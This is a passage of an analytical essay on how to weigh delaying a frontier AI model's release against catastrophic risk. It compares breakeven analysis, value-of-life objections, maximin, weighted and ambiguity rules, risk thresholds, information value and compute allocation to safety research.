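At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, people who are already comfortable gain little from getting richer. Even infinite wealth raises the cutoffs in the first column to only 7.1% and 2.6%. Longer lives raise the cutoffs far more because the added years directly offset the risk of death. The high figures in the last column therefore depend on a medical revolution that Jones assumes but does not forecast.

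Bostrom compares years of life. If superintelligent AI would extend the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97%. If it extended remaining life only to 60 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

These cutoffs apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, so a developer can't use them to reject a 90-day delay. By Bostrom's figure for daily deaths, about one person in 520 would die during those 90 days. Even if the technology would have saved all of them, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 520. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he finds the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because rapid progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress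 makes it pointless.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much to spend on making AI safer if development goes ahead. Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, half of which money could remove, and values a life at $10 million. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

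As a comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The example shows that a society will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of death below 1%, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. At $86,000 of GDP per person, spending that share would cost each person about $136,000 over ten years. It would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to measure the cost in ten-year periods of income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which would make spending look ten times as worthwhile as it is. With matching units, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the risk would have to be around 2.5% before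 any spending broke even. The median AI researcher puts the risk higher than that, so Jones may still be right that governments spend too little, even though a 1% risk doesn't support his figure.

Shulman and Thornley make a simpler argument that is easier to check in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including developing better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and researching AI safety. They expect these measures to cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

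That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the measures are worth $646 billion even with a low value of $7 million per life and all the benefits arriving after ten years, discounted at 7% a year. With the Department of Transportation's central value at the time, a 3% discount rate and what they consider a more realistic risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

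On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the measures break even if they lower the risk by 0.062 percentage points. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so the critical risk reduction is only 3.3% of that total, which sounds achievable. However, they offer little evidence for the reduction beyond their judgement that the measures would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

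The evidence is better for pandemics than for unprecedented events, because past pandemics show roughly how often they happen. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size have happened about once a century, which is a yearly chance of about 1%. Spending $32 billion a year on prevention would therefore break even if it lowered that chance to 0.8%.

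### Whether a statistical life can measure extinction

Many people object to multiplying $13 million by eight billion. The $13 million is based on small risks to individuals, often around 1 in 10,000. Nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid the death of everyone they know, and the product, $104 quadrillion, is far more money than exists.

The breakeven calculation doesn't require anyone to pay the total value of all 8 billion lives, which is meaningless as a price. A 1 in 21 million chance of extinction gives each person the same chance of dying, and at $13 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth about 60 cents per person. Eight billion people paying that much would cover the $5 billion. It is reasonable to ask whether they would pay it, and the risk to each person is smaller than the risks economists study.

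The method becomes unreliable when the risk to each person is large. At a 1% chance of extinction, the same value implies that each person would pay $130,000, which is more than most people earn in a year. So the objection applies more strongly to Jones's later paper than to the release example, even though both are about extinction. In his earlier paper, Jones partly avoids the objection by calculating welfare directly, though he still uses the value of a statistical life to set the value of a year of life today.

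The sixty-cent figure is also based on what Americans would pay, and people in poorer countries would pay less because they have less. If the worldwide average value of a statistical life were $2 million, the breakeven risk would be 1 in 3.2 million. A US agency that counted only American deaths would get about 1 in 880,000. Both calculations give some deaths less weight than others. That may be a sound way to decide how a country should spend its own money, but it is much harder to defend when a company in a rich country imposes the risk on people in poor ones.

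A further objection is that extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths. Jones accepts that his earlier model treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the risk of extinction is far worse, since extinction would end every family, culture and future generation. Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, raises the same doubt about the later paper in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He also points out that some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent concentration of political power, might kill nobody. The value of a statistical life does not measure the harm from those catastrophes.

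One reply is to treat the calculation as a minimum. If a delay is worthwhile when we count only the deaths of people now alive, counting future generations as well can't weaken the case, provided their lives would be worth living. Shulman and Thornley argue this way, estimating that about 80% of the life-years their measures would save belong to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worthwhile even without counting the distant future.

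Shulman and Thornley also warn against going much further. If a company counted 1,000 future lives for every present one, the breakeven risk in the example would fall to about 1 in 21 billion. A government that applied this reasoning consistently would have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and they think voters would reject such a policy. That is a good argument about what a democracy can adopt, but it doesn't show that future lives have little value.

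Even if the calculation leaves out future generations, no test could show that a release adds less than a 1 in 21 million chance of extinction. A company that had to prove this would fail after each 90-day delay and have to wait again. But if the delay would remove only a thousandth of the added risk, the breakeven figure rises to 1 in 21,000. Evidence about how much safer the model will be in 90 days can therefore change the decision more than agreement on whether a life is worth $7 million or $20 million.

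## Decision rules that do not need a single probability

Suppose experts can say only that releasing the model now would add between a 1 in a million and a 1 in 100 chance of the pandemic that kills 1.2 million people. The expected loss is then between $15.6 million and $156 billion. The 90-day delay costs $5 billion, and we assume for simplicity that it removes all the added risk.

The breakeven figure of 1 in 3,100 lies inside this range, so breakeven analysis gives no recommendation. Sunstein (2024) accepts in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that the method cannot help when the harms and benefits could each be anywhere from nothing to $900 billion and nobody can assign probabilities to them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases.

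### Maximin

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. For someone who knows nothing about the probabilities, it is sensible to choose the second.

In the release example, the worst outcome of releasing is a $15.6 trillion pandemic and the worst outcome of waiting is a $5 billion loss, so maximin favours delay. It would favour delay even at a cost of $15 trillion, because it ignores how unlikely the pandemic is, and here the risk is at most 1 in 100. A milder version compares the worst expected losses and would accept a delay that cost up to $156 billion.

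Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general. It can lead regulators to give up a great deal to avoid very little. In one of his later examples, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and regulators following maximin would ban it.

Sunstein still sees a place for maximin. The political philosopher John Rawls had defended it for situations where probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not cost a great deal.

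A single 90-day delay meets these conditions fairly well, since the pandemic would cost about 3,000 times as much as the delay. But if experts still give the same range after each delay, maximin will keep favouring another, at a cost of about $20 billion a year for one model. Sunstein warns that a society could spend so much on hazards of unknown probability that it had nothing left for those it knew to be 90% likely. Endless delay would also rule out what he calls "miracles", which for an AI model might include a major medical discovery.

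Economists have long objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that they are assuming the chooser has probabilities. He concedes that the objection is stronger when the probability is known to lie within a narrow range of small values. The range in the release example is wide, but its upper limit is still informative, so maximin is hard to defend there because it ignores that limit.

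A different objection is that caution gives no guidance when every option is dangerous. Sunstein argued in "The Paralyzing Principle" (Cato Institute, 2002) that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. Delaying a model's release has a worst case too, since someone might start the pandemic with an older model that has weaker safeguards.

Maximin ranks the options by their worst cases, so it does not forbid everything, but its ranking can flip. If delay could also end in the pandemic, delay's worst case would be the pandemic plus the $5 billion, and maximin would favour release. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by telling a frightening story about the other option. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic would exclude the wildest stories, but deciding which ones are realistic requires a rough judgement of probability.

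### Weighting the best and worst cases

A less extreme rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected outcomes. Farber, who proposed it as an alternative to breakeven analysis, explains that the weight on the worst case can reflect pessimism, concern about the size of the threat, or a hunch about which probability is more plausible.

If *w* is the weight on the worst case, the company should wait when:

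*w × $156 billion + (1 − w) × $15.6 million > $5 billion*

The rule favors waiting whenever *w* is above about 3.2%. Someone who gives the two ends of the range equal weight would count the loss from release as $78 billion and would wait.

Choosing the weight in this rule amounts to choosing a probability, unless the company has some other reason for the weight, such as a dislike of not knowing the odds. For example, a weight of 3.2% on a 1 in 100 risk gives the same result as a single probability of 1 in 3,100.

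Farber expects this rule to be less sensitive to errors in the range than breakeven analysis is. That holds here for the lower end, since replacing 1 in a million with 1 in a billion changes almost nothing, but not for the upper end. If the worst estimate were 1 in 1,000, justifying delay would require a weight of 32%.

The rule also uses only the lowest and highest estimates. Unless someone adjusts the weight, it gives the same result when nine experts say 1 in a million and one says 1 in 100 as when one says 1 in a million and nine say 1 in 100.

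Another option is to assume that all the possibilities are equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and in the example the average depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. If every probability in the range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 200. If every tenfold step is equally likely, so that the risk is as likely to be between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 920. Both averages favour delay, but they differ by a factor of more than four, and a decision-maker who doesn't know the probability has no reason to prefer either.

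The smooth ambiguity model, which the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, separates what people believe from how much they dislike uncertainty. The decision maker lists several possible sets of probabilities, gives each a weight, and calculates the expected result under each. They then apply a curved function that makes the worst results count for more, and take the weighted average.

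Suppose the company gives 2% weight to the 1 in 100 estimate and 98% to the 1 in a million estimate. The weighted average of the expected losses is $3.1 billion, which favours release. If the company instead squares each expected loss, takes the weighted average of the squares and then takes the square root, the result is $22 billion, which favours delay. This method favours delay once the 1 in 100 estimate has only about 0.1% of the weight.

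The model can help show whether two people disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be. Farber notes that it is hard to apply because someone has to specify the function and put numerical weights on the rival estimates, which may be impossible under deep uncertainty. Squaring is a convenient choice here, but no test could show it is the right one.

### Safe minimum standards and risk thresholds

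Sunstein cites experiments in which people chose how to distribute income. Most preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum over both maximin and the highest average with no minimum. Safe minimum standards apply a similar idea to risk by ruling out options known to be dangerous and leaving the rest open. They suit problems where nobody knows where the tipping point is, such as how small a fish population can get before it collapses.

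Farber cites a strict version of the standard for resources that people cannot live without, and a softer one in which crossing the threshold only triggers closer study of the costs and benefits. In the release example, a strict standard might forbid releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, while a softer one might require the 90-day delay. Both recommend releasing a model that lacks this ability. Both fail if nobody thought to list the dangerous ability.

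A risk threshold directly limits the probability of a specified harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed such thresholds for frontier models. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

One argument for setting a risk limit in advance is that it makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its finished model poses. A limit also leaves the company free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring particular safeguards could lock in poor ones. But a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to underestimate its risk, and risk estimates are unreliable even without that incentive.

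Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Researchers would work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold, and companies would then test for those capabilities. They thought the risk threshold should inform the decision but not determine it.

Even with a threshold, someone still has to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 1 in 10,000, and experts' estimates run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The regulator doesn't know whether the model complies. The company has to wait if the whole range must be below the limit, but it can release the model if the median estimate counts and most estimates are near the bottom of the range.

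Basing a capability threshold on an estimate has the advantage that people can make the estimate before a company has a finished model and a launch date. The drawback is that a mistake in the estimate then affects every later decision that relies on the threshold.

Practice since 2024 has mostly followed the capability half of the proposal. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often leave out safety margins for errors in testing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify a real danger but give no number to enforce consistently. Who should set the limits is also unsettled, though the 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should do it alone.

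In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month, with independent assessors enforcing the limit. The group thinks this is probably the best system, but warns that it would take longer to prepare than the alternatives and might be hard to run well.

Gan shows that such a ceiling also depends on the unmeasured productivity of safety research. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises both a ceiling close to this one and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if they had all the company's computing power, this would take 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes. Development can last at most 30 months, so the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy if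 safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed. The regulator therefore needs a lower bound on that productivity.

### Paying for information

None of these rules accounts for the value of learning more. Staged release lets a company act on what it learns, because it can start with limited access and still choose general release later.

Suppose the 90 days would show how dangerous the model is but would not make it safer. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the added risk is 1 in 100 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in a million. The model would produce $40 billion of benefits over two years if released now, or $35 billion if released after the delay. Giving a small group of trusted users access during the delay would produce $2 billion of benefits and is assumed to add almost no risk.

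| Choice today | Net benefit if dangerous (10%) | Net benefit if safe (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | −$116 billion | $40 billion | $24.4 billion |
| Wait, then release only if safe | $0 | $35 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Limited access, then general release only if safe | $2 billion | $37 billion | $33.5 billion |

The information is worth waiting for even though general release has a positive expected value today. Waiting gains $7.1 billion on average, and limited access adds another $2 billion.

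The result depends on the test's accuracy and speed. If the test never flags a safe model as dangerous but misses some dangerous ones, it must detect at least 41% of the dangerous models for waiting to be better than immediate release. With limited access, 25% is enough. Even a perfect test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 230 days, because after that the lost benefits exceed the harm avoided.

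Simply watching for a catastrophe would be much too slow. If the company ran the full 1 in 100 risk and no pandemic followed, the chance that the model is dangerous would fall only from 10% to 9.9%. The first stage has to produce other evidence, such as how often attackers defeat the safeguards.

That evidence has to come before general release if the weights will be open, or if a catastrophe could happen without warning.

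OMB's Circular A-4 advises agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lack data, though it notes that delay has costs. Deferring is cautious for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but an agency that defers a rule lets releases continue. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and it would be unwise to wait and learn.

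A longer wait also increases the danger from older models that stay in use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this danger as a risk that accumulates every month, separate from the danger of creating a stronger model.

### Minimising risk within a fixed cost

Cost-effectiveness analysis is another way to avoid estimating the probability. The company decides how much benefit it will give up, then looks for the option that reduces risk the most at that cost. Suppose a 90-day delay and stricter filters would each cost users $5 billion. If the delay removes half of the added risk and the filters remove 70%, the filters are the better choice whether the added risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 100.

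But this comparison can't show whether $5 billion is the right amount to spend. At a probability of 1 in a million, the filters prevent about $11 million of expected harm and are a waste of money. At 1 in 100, they prevent $109 billion, and the company should probably consider spending more.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies this approach to a whole company. Gan models an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, the company puts 50% of its computing power into making stronger models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. A regulator wants more safety research but limits customers' total loss over the period to the equivalent of about two months of service. The regulator also requires that no stage of development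 fall more than 12 months behind.

The extra computing power can come from customers, which immediately reduces their service, or from research on stronger models. Taking it from research slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but prolongs exposure to the models already in use. It also delays the end of development, when the computing power it used becomes available to customers.

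The better source of computing power for the safety research depends on how much customers could use after that day. Gan puts the funding threshold at 63.5% of the total. If customers could use more than that, finishing early is valuable to them, so the computing power should come out of their share. If they could use less, a delay does them little harm, and some of the computing power should also come from research on stronger models.

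This threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% or 75%. Provided safety research remains equally productive, a lower probability shrinks the benefit of both sources of computing power in the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. Two people with very different estimates of the risk could therefore agree on where the computing power should come from.

They could still disagree about how much customers value extra service and how much computing power research uses. The threshold falls to 43% if customers value extra service almost as much as the service they already have. It rises above 100% if the value of extra service falls quickly, in which case research should always contribute. If research on stronger models took more than 64% of computing power at full speed, slowing it would free computing power at a smaller loss, however much customers could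 use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure includes free users and some safety work.

Gan also tests minimax regret, a rule that picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. In the 90-day example, releasing could leave the company up to $151 billion worse off than waiting, while waiting could leave it at most $5 billion worse off than releasing, so the rule favors waiting. Gan's regulator must choose fixed shares of computing power without knowing which of 13 accounts of safety research is true. Under the ten in which safety work does not also make models more capable, the chosen shares raise the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points compared with an informed choice. Under the other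 three, the increase can be several percentage points.

A good use of a fixed budget can still leave an intolerable risk. Taking computing power from customers and doing most of the safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. These figures, like Gan's others, rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Anyone who believed either pair would want to give up far more than two months of service, but nothing in the method would prompt them to.

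### How the rules compare with breakeven analysis

Breakeven analysis is easier to check than most of these rules. A reader needs only the cost of the delay and the size of the loss to reproduce the 1 in 3,100, whereas few people could check a smooth ambiguity calculation. With a threshold, the limit is clear, but a doubtful estimate of whether the model meets it can go unnoticed. Farber is right, though, that weighting the best and worst cases makes it clearer what decides a close case. When the range of probabilities includes the breakeven figure, an official who uses breakeven analysis still has to judge how much weight each end of the range deserves, and may never write that judgement down.

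The methods also respond differently to changes in the highest credible risk. The last column of the table shows the results if new evidence raises that risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

| Method | Easiest way to manipulate it | Effect of the higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Breakeven analysis | Choose a convenient worst case | None, since the breakeven figure is still inside the range |
| Maximin | Invent a worse outcome for the other option | None, since it already favours delay |
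| Weighted best and worst cases | Stretch or trim the top of the range | Delay needs a weight of 0.3%, down from 3.2% |
| Smooth ambiguity, with squared losses | Adjust the weights or the function | Delay needs a weight of 0.001%, down from 0.1% |
| Risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Produce a low estimate | None, since the top of the range was already over the limit |
| Waiting for a test | Exaggerate what the test can detect | The test must catch 79% of dangerous models, up from 41% |
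| Least risk at a fixed cost | Set the budget too low | None, if the safeguards remove the same shares of the risk |

Farber thinks having to state a best and a worst case encourages officials to consider a wider range of outcomes. He also notes that it could encourage interest groups to exaggerate, though they already have reasons to do that. Exaggeration works especially well on the two weighted rules because they respond most strongly to the top of the range. The rules that don't respond to the top of the range are harder to manipulate this way, but they also wouldn't respond to a real tenfold increase in the danger.

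Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for deciding under deep uncertainty, some of them common in climate planning, remain largely untested for frontier AI. A developer that chooses among these methods after seeing its test results can pick one that supports the decision it prefers. If most experts put the probability of catastrophe near 1 in a million and one puts it at 1 in 100, the developer could justify release by applying a threshold to the median estimate, or justify delay by using maximin. It should therefore commit to a decision rule, and to a way of combining the experts' estimates, before the tests begin.
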